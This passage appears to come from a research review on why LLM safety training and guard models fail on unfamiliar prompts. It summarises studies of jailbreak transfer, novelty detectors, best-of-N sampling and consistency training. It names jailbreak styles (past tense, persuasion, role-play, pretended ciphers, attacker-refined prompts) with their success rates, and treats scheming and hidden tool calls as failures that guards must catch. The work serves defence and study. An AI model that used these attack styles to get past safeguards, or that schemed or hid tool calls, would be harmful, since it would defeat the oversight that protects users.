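A guard trained on six new types may do well on the seventh only because the seventh resembles one of the six. To allow for this, they compared two arrangements. In the "union", they trained separate guards, each on the original data plus one new type, and counted a failure as caught if any guard trained on another type flagged it. In the "all-but-one", they trained a single guard on the original data plus all six other types. Both can benefit from a resemblance between two types, so if the single guard does better than the union, the extra benefit should come from the variety of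 types it was trained on.

The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B, again as recall in percent, with the detectors' results for comparison.

| Type of failure | Original guard | Original guard with both detectors | Union | All but one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 70.0 | 68.6 | 61.2 |
| Missing tools | 0.6 | 0.7 | 28.4 | 30.7 |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8 | 2.2 | 23.5 | 40.7 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
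| Scheming | 37.1 | 51.4 | 58.4 | 81.6 |
| Sycophancy | 49.9 | 59.9 | 58.8 | 58.2 |
| Controlling | 82.7 | 89.7 | 90.7 | 88.5 |
| Average | 31.3 | 39.2 | 47.0 | 51.8 |

The single guard was far better than the union on scheming and hidden tool calls, and no better on jailbreaks, sycophancy or controlling. The advantage on scheming appeared in all six models, but the advantage on hidden tool calls did not. With Qwen2.5 32B, the union caught 3.9% of hidden tool calls and the single guard caught 0.5%. Feng and colleagues conclude that variety helps with some unfamiliar failures but that developers shouldn't rely on it alone.

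The comparison probably disadvantages variety more than intended. Each guard in the union has its own threshold, which allows false alarms on 1% of familiar safe conversations, so six guards together could raise false alarms on up to 6%. The single guard is held to 1%. Since a looser threshold raises recall, a single guard that only equals the union has arguably done better.

Training also did better than the detectors on average, 51.8% to 39.2% (last row). Much of this lead comes from scheming and the two kinds of tool deception, which resemble each other, and the detectors did better on jailbreaks. The developer would also have to know about six other kinds of failure to train on them. Detectors don't require this knowledge, which is the strongest argument for using them. But neither approach reached 2% on insecure code.

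### Novelty as the whole defence

A more ambitious proposal does without the guard and relies on novelty alone. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) describe T3, a detector that learns only from about 40,000 safe English prompts. It embeds each new prompt with three models, measures the pattern of its nearest safe neighbours and flags the prompt if that pattern is unusual. They report state-of-the-art results across 18 benchmarks, and one version had an AUROC between 0.977 and 0.982 on toxic text in each of 14 languages.

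This doesn't necessarily contradict the Swahili result, because the two tests use different safe text. In T3's main results, the harmful text comes from each benchmark and the safe text comes from Ganguly and colleagues' own held-out English corpus, so a detector that flagged everything in Turkish would score almost perfectly on Turkish. MOOD's guard with Mahalanobis distance, which flagged 98.4% of harmless Swahili conversations, would probably have scored very well on such a test. T3's high scores therefore don't show that it would let harmless Turkish prompts through.

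T3 does much worse when safe and harmful text look alike. On XSTest, where safe and harmful prompts share alarming words, its two versions had AUROCs of 0.58 and 0.68. On HH-RLHF, with the answers people preferred treated as safe and those they rejected as harmful, no method, including T3, did much better than chance. Ganguly and colleagues blame the data, because many of the preferred answers are toxic and nearly identical to the rejected ones. That is a fair objection to using HH-RLHF as a safety test, but it also means that T3 depends on harmful text being separate from safe text.

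Ganguly and colleagues regard this as true of jailbreaks by definition, since a jailbreak must depart from natural language to work. But the past-tense questions that jailbroke GPT-4o were in natural language. T3 did detect harmful requests disguised as study questions with an AUROC of 0.98, although a detector could also score well there by recognising the style of the disguise. Ganguly and colleagues suggest using T3 to screen for outliers and leaving cases near the boundary to a model that can reason about intent, which is similar to what Feng and colleagues built.

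Developers can also look for unforeseen failures without measuring novelty. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to find misbehaviour from users' reactions to it. Someone who opens a music app and finds no playlist may well come back and complain, which would reveal a kind of failure that MOOD's detectors almost never caught. But the user whose data went out in a hidden email would not know to complain until much later.

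## Models trained on the same data that fail on different prompts

A novelty score computed from a prompt and a training set is the same for every model trained on that set. If novelty decided which prompts a model fails on, those models would all fail on the same prompts. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested how closely the failures of such models match in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*.

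The base models came from DataDecide, a public collection built for comparing pretraining data. It covers 25 data recipes, each a particular choice of sources, filtering and mixing. Each recipe has three 1-billion-parameter models trained from different pretraining seeds, the random numbers that set a model's initial weights and the order of its pretraining data. Chang and colleagues gave each of the 75 models the same post-training twice, with the same safety data in a different order each time, which produced 150 models.

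They then sampled 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 harmful requests written as jailbreaks. The guard model WildGuard labelled each response as a refusal or not. A model's failure rate on a prompt is the share of its responses that are non-refusals, roughly $1 - H(x)$ in the earlier notation.

The researchers had used Tulu 3's 8-gram rule to remove prompts that overlapped with the post-training data, so the remaining prompts were new by that measure. The models still complied in only about 28% of responses, after a correction for WildGuard's mistakes. However, some of the prompts' novelty was superficial, because the safety data and the test prompts both drew on WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks.

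### How closely the failures match

Two models built on the same pretraining run, which Chang and colleagues call twins, had failure rates that correlated at 0.984 across prompts. The correlation averaged 0.811 for two runs of the same recipe and 0.779 for runs of different recipes. This order held for all 25 recipes. Most of the drop came with a new pretraining run, and changing the data as well lowered the correlation only a little further.

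| | Twins | Same recipe, different run | Different recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of failure rates | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| Second model's failure rate on the first model's worst tenth of prompts, relative to the first's | 99.4% | 93.1% | 91.9% |
| Prompts with a failure rate of at least 90% on one model that also reach it on the other | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |
| Leads of 10–20 points between two attack templates that the other model reverses | 2.2% | 25.3% | 26.6% |

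As the second row shows, a jailbreak that works very well on one run usually works on another too, which is a reason not to exaggerate the differences. Which attack works best varies much more between runs. Of 91 hand-written templates, the most successful one on a model was also the most successful on its twin in 67% of pairs, but on another run of the same recipe in only 27%. Each template was tested on only 5 to 24 prompts, so templates with similar success rates could easily swap ranks by chance, but this affects twins as well.

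A model's failure rates across prompts were distinctive enough to identify its pretraining run. When Chang and colleagues matched one model from each of the 75 runs to the model with the most similar failure rates, the match always came from the same run. With just 50 randomly chosen prompts, this worked 98% of the time. They identified the data recipe of a model from a held-out run for only 24 of 50 models, compared with two expected by chance.

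Runs agree partly because certain templates are effective against every model and certain requests are easy for every model to refuse. In 1,212 of the prompts, each template appeared with several requests and each request with several templates, so the researchers could estimate and subtract both effects. The gap between twins and other runs of the same recipe then grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Much of the difference between runs therefore seems to be in which templates work with which requests.

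### Sampling noise and labelling errors

Twenty responses give only a rough estimate of a failure rate. Two identical models that each fail on a prompt half the time might easily fail 8 times and 12 times, so even identical models would not correlate perfectly. The correlations above include a correction for this that Charles Spearman published in 1904:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{ab}}{\sqrt{\rho_a \rho_b}}$$

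Here $r_{ab}$ is the measured correlation between models $a$ and $b$, and $\rho$ is a model's reliability, the estimated correlation between its failure rates and those from 20 fresh responses. Chang and colleagues split each model's responses into two sets of ten, calculated the correlation $h$ between the two sets' failure rates, and used $\rho = 2h/(1+h)$ to adjust for the smaller sets. Among twelve models trained with one recipe, the measured correlation was 0.930 for twins and 0.767 for different runs, and reliability was around 0.945. Dividing by 0.945 gives corrected correlations of about 0.98 and 0.81.

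The correction appears to work. The researchers repeated the post-training of these twelve models with the same seeds, changing only how they divided the work among processors. The repeats correlated with the originals at 0.945 before the correction and 0.9999 after it.

WildGuard's labels are a bigger worry. In a check against human labels, only about 53% of the responses it labelled as non-refusals were actually non-refusals. Twins often write nearly identical responses, so WildGuard could make the same mistake on both, and the twins would look more alike than they are. To test for this, two of the authors labelled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model wrote each one or how WildGuard had labelled it.

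Under the human labels, the correlation was 0.635 between twins and 0.479 between different runs. Both are low because the test used only three responses per prompt and no noise correction. The difference of 0.156 has a wide 95% interval (0.036 to 0.294), but it excludes zero. The ratio of the two correlations, which should be less sensitive to noise, is 0.75, compared with 0.82 in the main results. So there is no sign that the guard's errors created the disagreement between runs, though four models are too few to measure the disagreement precisely.

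### Repeating a run from the same seed

Repeating a run from its own seed did not reproduce its failures, so a different seed does not fully explain the difference between runs. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more from the same initial weights, with the same data in the same order. Computations on graphics processors are not exactly repeatable, and in a test of such repeats the weights differed after the first training step. The original and its two repeats correlated at 0.844 on average, compared with 0.814 for runs from different seeds and 0.985 for twins.

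Each of two further runs shared only its initial weights or only its data order with an earlier run. The correlation was 0.822 for pairs that shared either one and 0.823 for pairs that shared neither.

Even the small advantage of sharing a seed may be due to chance. On harmless prompts, the three runs from one seed agreed less with each other (0.819) than runs from different seeds did (0.851). A shared seed should not make models less alike, so a few runs probably happen to resemble each other more or less than usual. Even a complete description of the training, including the seed, therefore leaves much of the difference between runs unexplained.

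### A limit on scores computed from the prompt

Chang and colleagues did not measure novelty, but a limit on novelty scores can be derived from their correlations. The derivation is not in their paper and depends on some assumptions. Let $f_i(x)$ be the true failure rate of run $i$ on prompt $x$, and suppose that

$$f_i(x) = c(x) + u_i(x)$$

where $c$ is common to all runs of a recipe and $u_i$ is particular to one run. Assume that $u_i$ has the same variance in every run. Assume also that, across prompts, it is uncorrelated with $c$, with the corresponding part of any other run, and with any score $s(x)$ computed from the prompt and the data alone. The correlation between two runs is then the common share of the variance:

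$$\text{corr}(f_1, f_2) = \frac{\text{Var}(c)}{\text{Var}(c) + \text{Var}(u)} = 0.811$$

The score can be related to $f_1$ only through $c$, and it does best if it matches $c$ perfectly. Therefore

$$|\text{corr}(s, f_1)| \le \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(c)}{\text{Var}(c) + \text{Var}(u)}} = \sqrt{0.811} \approx 0.90$$

No such score can explain more than about 81% of the variance in one model's failure rates, whether it uses n-gram overlap, perplexity under a fixed model, distance in a separate embedding model, or any combination of them.

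The assumption most open to doubt is that the score is unrelated to the run-specific part, since a score could match one run's peculiarities by luck. It could not do so for many runs at once. If $n$ runs have an average pairwise correlation $r$, the average correlation of any score with all of them is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)r}{n}}$$

This is 0.95 for two runs and 0.93 for three, and it approaches 0.90 as the number of runs grows. It follows from the variance of the sum of the runs' standardised failure rates, without assuming independence.

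The 81% limit is high, and no novelty score discussed so far has come close to it. It rules out only the strong claim that novelty determines which prompts a model fails on. The limit is much lower for the pairing of templates with requests. After the researchers subtracted the separate effects of templates and requests, the correlation between runs was 0.525 below the twins', so it can have been at most about 0.48. A prompt-based score could then explain no more than about half of the remaining variance.

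A score that ignores the pretraining data has a limit of $\sqrt{0.779}$, or 0.88. Accounting for those data could therefore add only about three percentage points to the variance explained, at least for these recipes. All 25 come from five source datasets and consist mostly of web text, so a more unusual corpus might make a larger difference. The safety data were the same in all 150 models, so this comparison can't show how much a prompt's distance from the safety data matters.

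A prompt's novelty might still predict whether runs will disagree on it, even if it can't predict which run will fail. Runs of one training recipe correlated at 0.890 on plain harmful requests and 0.814 on jailbreaks, possibly because training leaves more to chance on prompts unlike those in the safety data. But the correlation on harmless prompts was also lower, at 0.851, and the three sets of prompts differ in more than novelty.

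A score computed from a model's own activations can differ between training runs, so the limit on prompt-based scores doesn't apply to it, but it can still be inaccurate. Chang and colleagues measured each prompt's score along the model's own refusal direction in twelve models trained with the same recipe. The score's correlation with the failure rates was between −0.55 and −0.78, so it explained 30% to 61% of the variance, less than a perfect prompt-based score could explain.

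The activations contain some information specific to each run. In three pairs of runs, the researchers adjusted one model's refusal score on each prompt to match the other model's, allowing for differences in average and spread. The correlation between their failures rose from 0.80–0.84 to 0.89–0.90, about halfway to the twins' level. When they assigned the other model's scores to the wrong prompts, the correlation fell.

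### How often a model fails

The data recipe matters much more for how often a model fails than for which prompts it fails on. Correlation ignores differences in average failure rate, so two models would correlate perfectly even if one failed ten percentage points more often on every prompt. Chang and colleagues therefore analysed the average failure rates separately. The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in these rates, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. The interval for the recipe's share is very wide, from 12% to 70%.

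After correction for WildGuard's errors, the average failure rate ranged from about 25% to 35% across recipes. Testing one model per recipe is an unreliable way to choose the safer data. In 23.4% of cases, comparing two recipes using one model from each gave the opposite order to comparing them using all the models.

Random variation in fine-tuning can also change the overall failure rate. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on the same instruction data had a harmfulness score on SORRY-Bench of 0.73 with one random seed and 0.82 with another.

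The limit on novelty scores doesn't apply to these averages. If pretraining data made a whole set of jailbreaks less familiar, the failure rate could rise or fall on all of them without changing which ones were hardest to refuse.

### Whether larger models would differ as much

All these models are far smaller than the assistants most people use. For one recipe, Chang and colleagues also tested models with 150 million and 300 million parameters. Different runs correlated at 0.784 and 0.770 respectively, compared with 0.814 at 1 billion. This is too little evidence of a trend to extrapolate to larger models. Testing them directly would take a lot of computing time, since another group's ten 7-billion-parameter runs took about 15,000 processor-hours each.

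The models were also not very safe. The twelve models of one recipe refused only 70% to 78% of plain harmful requests, by WildGuard's labels. They probably have many borderline prompts, where a small difference between runs can change the answer. A leading model with much more safety training should have fewer borderline prompts, but they might make up most of its remaining failures. The disagreement between runs of such a model could therefore be larger or smaller.

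When the researchers replaced the safety data for one recipe with other public data, the gap between twins and different runs was 0.178, compared with 0.175 before, so the result is less likely to depend on the particular data used. All the models still had the same architecture and went through the same kind of post-training.

### Attacks that are close in meaning

An earlier study, *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, May 2026), seems to give embedding similarity a larger role. It tested whether attack categories with similar meanings produce similar patterns of behaviour across 82 models from 24 providers.

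The researchers gave the models 70 prompts in each of 11 harmful categories, embedded the responses, and calculated the distance between every pair of models. These distances form a map for each category that shows which models respond alike. The researchers then measured how far apart the categories were in two ways, by the average embedding of their attack prompts and by the difference between their maps. The two measures had a correlation of 0.649, so categories with similar prompt embeddings tend to divide the models in similar ways.

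This doesn't show that a model that fails on one prompt will fail on a similar one. The maps use embeddings of whole responses, which reflect topic and style as well as refusal, and the calculation doesn't include a judge's rating of harmfulness. Similar questions should produce responses on similar topics from any model, so some correlation would be likely even if safety training played no part. Averaging over categories also hides differences between prompts, and some categories are odd mixtures, such as hate speech, into which the researchers merged a small self-harm category.

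Harmless prompts worked about as well as a typical harmful category for predicting how often attacks succeed on a model. Helm and colleagues suggest that the maps capture a model's general behaviour rather than weaknesses in particular categories. They could identify the most vulnerable quarter of the models well using responses to only 50 prompts instead of 2,622. This agrees with Chang and colleagues' distinction, since predicting how often a model fails is different from predicting which prompts it fails on.

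The link with meaning is much weaker for individual prompts. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) found that similarity in meaning between two harmful requests explained at most 4.8% of the variation in whether an attack optimised for one also worked on the other.

### Models that represent prompts alike

Similarity between models may be a better guide to whether a jailbreak transfers than similarity between prompts. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested this on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They gave each model 10,329 adversarial prompts, made by applying 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 requests, and scored ten responses to each prompt.

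The researchers measured the similarity of two models using only harmless prompts. For each of 10,000 prompts, they found the 100 other prompts with the closest activations in each model, then calculated how much the two sets overlapped. To measure transfer, they tested how well a jailbreak's average score on one model predicted whether it would succeed on the other.

Jailbreaks transferred reliably between all pairs of models with very similar activations. Some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer, so similar activations may be sufficient for shared failures but are apparently not necessary. The link between similarity and transfer was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models are that large, and five of those six belong to two families. Models in the same family may share training data and methods as well as similar activations. Training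 one model to imitate another's harmless answers made their activations more similar and increased transfer, which suggests the link is at least partly causal.

Chang and colleagues' twins fit this pattern because they share a pretrained model and fail on nearly the same prompts. *One Leak Away* (2025) likewise reports that a pretrained model's activations can be used to predict which jailbreaks will transfer to a fine-tuned version the predictor has not seen.

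Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks succeed because of a deeper flaw in how models represent prompts, and not merely because safety training fails to generalise out-of-distribution. The two explanations are compatible, because a prompt might be far from the safety data in one model's activations and close to it in another's. Models with similar activations would then have similar gaps in their safety training. The evidence is a much stronger argument against measuring a prompt's novelty from its text alone than against measuring it from its activations in each model.

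Nobody seems to have applied Angell and colleagues' measure to models from different training runs on the same data. Chang and colleagues have released their models' weights, so this would be fairly easy. If models that fail on different jailbreaks had almost the same neighbours for harmless prompts, the measure would be too coarse to explain why their failures differ.

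## Whether a failing model lacks the safe response or does not produce it

Chang and colleagues drew 20 responses to every prompt because a model can refuse a request in one sample and comply in the next. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, found this even with plain harmful requests. Larsen gave 876 of them to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature (which controls how random the word choice is). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one kind of answer (refusal, partial answer or full answer).

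Repeated sampling might help distinguish a model that lacks the safe response from one that has it but does not produce it, since a model that refuses a prompt even occasionally seems to have the response.

### Sampling until a safe answer appears

In *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) used repeated sampling to test whether a refusal-trained model can respond safely to jailbreaks unlike its refusal data. (This is Haoyu Wang, not the Wang of *False Sense of Security*.) They took pretrained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and trained them on 5,000 plain harmful requests paired with refusals, along with 30,000 helpful examples. They then tested the models on other plain requests and on four kinds of jailbreak.

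The table gives attack success rates in percent, from an earlier version of the paper titled *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*. "Single" means one answer in which the model takes the most probable token at every step. "Best of 8" means the researchers generated eight answers with some randomness and scored the best one.

| Type of prompt | 8B, single | 8B, best of 8 | 8B, best of 64 | 70B, single | 70B, best of 8 | 70B, best of 128 |
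|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 45.5 | 20.5 | 5.0 | 70.0 | 37.0 | 13.0 |
| Pretended cipher | 58.0 | 34.0 | 16.5 | 94.5 | 71.0 | 35.0 |
| Past tense | 50.0 | 32.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 | 29.0 | 17.0 |
| Persuasion | 92.0 | 64.0 | 32.0 | 72.0 | 48.0 | 14.0 |

The average success rate of the four kinds of jailbreak on the smaller model fell from 61% to 18%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have enough latent knowledge about safety, most of it from pretraining, but that refusal training fails to elicit this knowledge consistently.

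The drop requires much less of a model than it may seem to. If each sample has an independent chance $p$ of being safe, the chance that $N$ samples contain at least one safe answer is

$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

If a model gives a safe response with probability $p = 0.2$, the probability that at least one of $N = 16$ independent samples is safe is $1 - 0.8^{16}$, or about 97%. A model that answers a harmful request four times out of five will therefore nearly always pass a best-of-16 test.

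| Chance of a safe answer per sample | 1 sample | 16 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 15% | 47% |
| 5% | 5% | 56% | 96% |
| 20% | 20% | 97% | Over 99.9% |

The chance of a safe answer also varied a great deal between prompts. With eight samples per request, persuasion still succeeded on 64% of requests. If every request had the same chance of a safe answer, 64 samples, or eight batches of eight, would have reduced this to $0.64^8$, about 3%. Instead, persuasion succeeded on 32%, or 16 of the 50 requests. The model may still have had a weak tendency to refuse these 16, since finding no safe answer in 64 samples is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true rate of up to 4.6%. But the evidence for latent knowledge doesn't extend to them.

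### What a safe sample proves

Researchers who study mathematical reasoning have had a similar argument. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) counted a problem as within a model's capacity if the model solved it at least once in many attempts, but warned that some successes could be guesses. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, show how much guessing can inflate this measure. On a set of probability questions with only 30 different answers, a model solved every question when given 8,192 attempts at each. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves multiple-choice tests out of its many-sample comparison for the same reason.

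A refusal is even easier to produce by chance than a correct multiple-choice answer, because the same sentence is correct for every harmful prompt. A model that refused 5% of all prompts at random, regardless of their content, would produce at least one refusal in 64 samples 96% of the time, even though it could not recognise harmful prompts.

To rule this out, the researchers would need to sample just as often from harmless prompts in the same disguises, such as a harmless question inside the same role-play. Suppose a model refuses each harmful prompt in 20% of samples and each harmless one in 1%. The model clearly distinguishes them to some extent, and a best-of-16 test would show this, because 97% of the harmful prompts and 15% of the harmless ones would get at least one refusal. With 128 samples, the figures would be nearly 100% and 72%, so a larger $N$ makes the comparison less informative.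 Comparing the refusal rates per sample would be better.

The result also depends on how the best answer is chosen, but Wang and colleagues describe only the sampling. If an attack counts as failed whenever the judge, the guard model Llama Guard 3, labels any of the $N$ answers safe, the judge's selection contributes to the measured safety. The judge also has an advantage over the model because it sees each answer next to the original harmful request, without the disguise. The opposite rule, which counts an attack as successful if any answer is harmful, fits an attacker who can keep trying. Under that rule, a model with a 20% chance of giving a safe answer would almost never withstand 16 attempts. Andriushchenko and Flammarion scored their 20 past-tense attempts this way.

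The judge's mistakes also accumulate as more answers are sampled. With an error rate of 1%, it would call at least one of 64 harmful answers safe 47% of the time. Some answers may also be safe only because they are incoherent. Larsen saw the lowest compliance at the highest temperature and warns that the models may have been less coherent there. Wang and colleagues drew their multiple samples at the same temperature but their single answers at zero, so the change in temperature could account for part of the drop. Reporting a single answer at the higher temperature would have separated the effect of temperature from the effect of drawing more samples.

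Models with no explicit safety training also produce safe answers. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, drew 50 responses to each of 10,813 prompts from three such models. A separate scoring model rated at least one response safe for all but 11.5% of prompts in two of the models and all but 34.4% in the third. This fits the view that safety knowledge comes from pretraining, but it also shows that a best-of-$N$ result is weak evidence of what refusal training added.

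Dragoi and colleagues suggest measuring the share of problems that a model solves with at least a given reliability $\tau$. On a set of unfamiliar mathematics problems, one model solved 14.9% of them at least a fifth of the time but only 1.1% at least four fifths of the time. The equivalent for safety is the share of prompts with $H(x) \geq \tau$. This share includes prompts for which the model has some tendency to respond safely when $\tau$ is low, but only the handled prompts when $\tau$ is near 1.

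### Shortcuts in refusal training

Wang and colleagues explain the failures with a result from research on domain adaptation, which studies how well a model trained on one kind of data does on another. In its informal version,

$$\epsilon_{\text{test}} \leq \epsilon_{\text{train}} + d(p_{\text{train}}, p_{\text{test}}) + \lambda$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error, in this case the attack success rate, and $d$ measures how differently the model represents training and test prompts. $\lambda$ is error that this kind of model can't avoid. Because the refusal-trained models rarely failed on plain requests, Wang and colleagues look for the cause in $d$.

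Wang and colleagues plotted the models' activations along the main directions of variation. Plain harmful requests were clearly separate from harmless ones, but jailbreak prompts lay away from the plain harmful requests and overlapped with the harmless ones. In models trained with two other methods, which intervene in the activations, every kind of harmful prompt was separate from the harmless ones. They conclude that a short fixed refusal is so easy to learn that the model relies on superficial shortcuts to decide when to give it.

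The conclusion is plausible, but the inequality sets only an upper limit on the error. A large $d$ allows many failures without causing any, and a plot of a few directions doesn't measure $d$. The plots also make the missing comparison more important. If a model represents disguised harmful requests much like harmless ones, it might refuse both at the same low rate.

More training data of the same kind did not reliably help. When the researchers increased the number of harmful requests from 800 to 5,000, the success rate of past-tense attacks on the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 66% to 50%, but that of hand-written jailbreaks rose from 31.5% to 45.5%. The researchers also increased the number of helpful examples by a larger factor, from 2,500 to 30,000, which may have made the model more compliant.

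### Reasoning from guidelines

Wang and colleagues then trained the models to reason about each request before answering. To create the training data, they gave GPT-4o each harmful request with guidelines for working in steps, criticising its own reasoning, rating the safety of that reasoning from 0 to 1, and taking the rating into account in its final answer. They kept only the responses that followed the guidelines and ended in a refusal. They removed the guidelines from the prompts before training so that the models would learn to reason this way unprompted.

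The table compares the two kinds of training by attack success rate, again in percent and for single answers. The last two rows are for prompts that an attacking model refined over several rounds.

| Type of jailbreak | 8B, refusals | 8B, guidelines | 70B, refusals | 70B, guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 45.5 | 4.0 | 70.0 | 4.0 |
| Pretended cipher | 58.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 | 0.0 |
| Past tense | 50.0 | 17.0 | 40.0 | 19.0 |
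| Persuasion | 92.0 | 44.0 | 72.0 | 38.0 |
| Refined by an attacking model | 96.0 | 68.0 | 94.0 | 58.0 |
| The same, with an added guideline | 96.0 | 14.0 | 84.0 | 4.0 |

The training requests contained no jailbreaks, so the gains come from a different way of responding to plain requests. The gains are large, although persuasion still worked about 40% of the time.

The last row is better evidence than best-of-$N$ sampling that a failing model has the safe response but does not produce it. The researchers noticed that most of the successful prompts invented a role or scenario, so they added an instruction to take safety seriously even in virtual situations. The larger model's failure rate fell from 58% to 4% without further training. It must already have been able to refuse nearly all of these prompts. The same instruction helped the refusal-trained models much less, so the ability to use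 such a reminder apparently came from the guideline training.

In its reasoning, one of the intermediate models described its own draft as extremely harmful and rated it 0.0 for safety, but its final answer complied anyway. The researchers therefore added the guideline that ties the final answer to the rating. In a smaller experiment, reasoning in steps reduced the success rate of hand-written jailbreaks only from 31.5% to 30.0%. Adding self-criticism and a rating reduced it to 11.0%, and also tying the answer to the rating reduced it to 4.5%. Extra computation alone therefore explains little of the improvement on these jailbreaks, which seems to come from the model checking its reasoning for safety and acting on the result.

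Over-refusal could still explain some of the gains. The helpfulness tests covered programming, mathematics and tool use, where the guideline-trained models scored two to three points higher on average than the refusal-trained ones. A model that refused every role-play or every question about the past would do just as well on those tests. Refusal can also be extended without explicit reasoning. With the two methods that intervene in the activations, persuasion succeeded on 2% and 4% of requests for Llama 3 8B Instruct, compared with 26% for guideline training on the same model.

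Work in 2026 continued in this direction but didn't settle which part of the reasoning helps. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-S*, say that the most effective form of safety reasoning is hard to design by hand. They repeatedly have the model reason from safety rules and train it on the results, and they report better protection against jailbreaks than earlier methods gave. *SAVeR$^2$* (November 2026) uses reinforcement learning with rewards for safe behaviour. It raised the share of jailbreaks from WildJailbreak that Qwen3-4B-Thinking resisted from 84% to 100%. The model already reasoned before this training and still failed on 16%, so a model that can reason may not apply that ability to safety. Reinforcement learning can still leave models vulnerable, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports a 71.4% success rate for a jailbreak that combines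 several techniques.

### Answering a disguised request like the plain one

Consistency training uses the model's own behaviour on plain requests as the standard. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of a model. One copy, the teacher, stays fixed and reads the plain harmful request $x$. The other, the student, reads a disguised version $\tilde{x}$ and writes an answer $y$. For each token of that answer, they calculate

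$$\delta_t = \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{x}) - \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that a copy gives to the token. Training reduces this difference. Suppose the student gives a compliant opening word a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.001. Then $\delta$ is about 6.4, and training makes the word less likely. If the student gives the first word of a refusal 0.1 and the teacher gives it 0.9, $\delta$ is about −2.2, and the word becomes more likely. Nobody has to write a refusal for the student to copy.

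In May 2026, Han and colleagues used 100 pairs of plain and disguised requests for consistency training, then tested on 100 different requests disguised in the same style, mostly as role-plays and scenarios. They also trained a separate attacking model against each defended model and gave it up to 40 attempts at each of 83 requests it had not trained on. The table shows the percentages of successful attacks and of correct answers on tests of other abilities, before and after consistency training.

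| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, fixed jailbreaks | 31.6 → 0.0 | 37.8 → 0.0 | 36.2 → 1.1 |
| Attack success, trained attacker | 95 → 0.0 | 100 → 1.2 | 94 → 0.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 40.9 → 43.4 | 57.1 → 37.9 | 62.6 → 57.6 |
| Mathematics | 89.2 → 88.6 | 80.8 → 59.2 | 90.6 → 88.4 |
| Following instructions exactly | 84.3 → 68.4 | 84.1 → 76.2 | 74.1 → 62.1 |

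An earlier form of consistency training records the teacher's refusals once and has the student imitate them. It did about as well on the fixed jailbreaks, but the trained attacker succeeded on 16.9% of requests to Qwen3-4B and 12.0% of those to Qwen3-8B. The attacker never succeeded against gpt-oss-20b trained this way, but that model's mathematics score had fallen from 90.6% to 6.8%, so it was hardly usable.

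The title's claim of "minimal" degradation is fairly accurate for two of the three models on science and mathematics, but Qwen3-8B lost about 20 points on both. All three also became clearly worse at following instructions. On gpt-oss-20b, the new method degraded performance much less than imitation did.

Han and colleagues write that their method "does not introduce new knowledge", and its design supports this. The teacher is the original model, so training can give the student only responses that the model already produced for the plain request. Training adds a connection between the disguised request and that response. The repairs with reworded examples and with one example per strategy probably did much the same. The model already had the refusal but may not have had a rule that extended it to role-plays, so whether it learned something new depends on which of these we count as the safe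 response.

Another of the paper's experiments more cleanly separates whether a model knows a fact from whether it uses it. The teacher received a question and a safety fact, such as that children under two shouldn't eat uncut cherry tomatoes, while the student received only the question. The training facts concerned medicines, older people, chemicals and cybersecurity, and the test facts concerned animals, children and the outdoors. Training could therefore make a model use the test facts more readily but could not teach them. The new method did better than imitation on two of three models and matched it on the third. On one of the models, however, a score for answering related harmless questions fell from 0.89 to 0.81.

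In the jailbreak experiment, the student may have learned simply to refuse all role-plays. Every training pair ended in a refusal, so a student following that rule would have done perfectly in training. The test requests came in the same style and would not have revealed the problem. The method could easily include harmless requests paired with role-play versions of themselves, so that the teacher would reward the student for answering them.

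### Refusal as one fixed output

Zhang and colleagues examined what a model learns from a refusal. They gave Llama 3 8B Instruct 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests. Half of its answers to the harmful requests began with the same few words, while the most common opening among its other answers appeared in about 1% of them. They argue that such refusals are a single output, nearly independent of the content of the prompt.

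To test this, they fine-tuned a model on harmful requests with three kinds of answer: a fixed refusal, a fixed sentence unrelated to safety, and safe responses written for each request. The model learned both fixed sentences almost perfectly within about 100 training steps and also gave them to harmful requests outside the training data. The responses written for each request never became a single memorized output. The initial correction to the model's output layer during training was also similar in size for the two fixed sentences (58.6 and 54.4) and far smaller for the responses written for each request (7.3).

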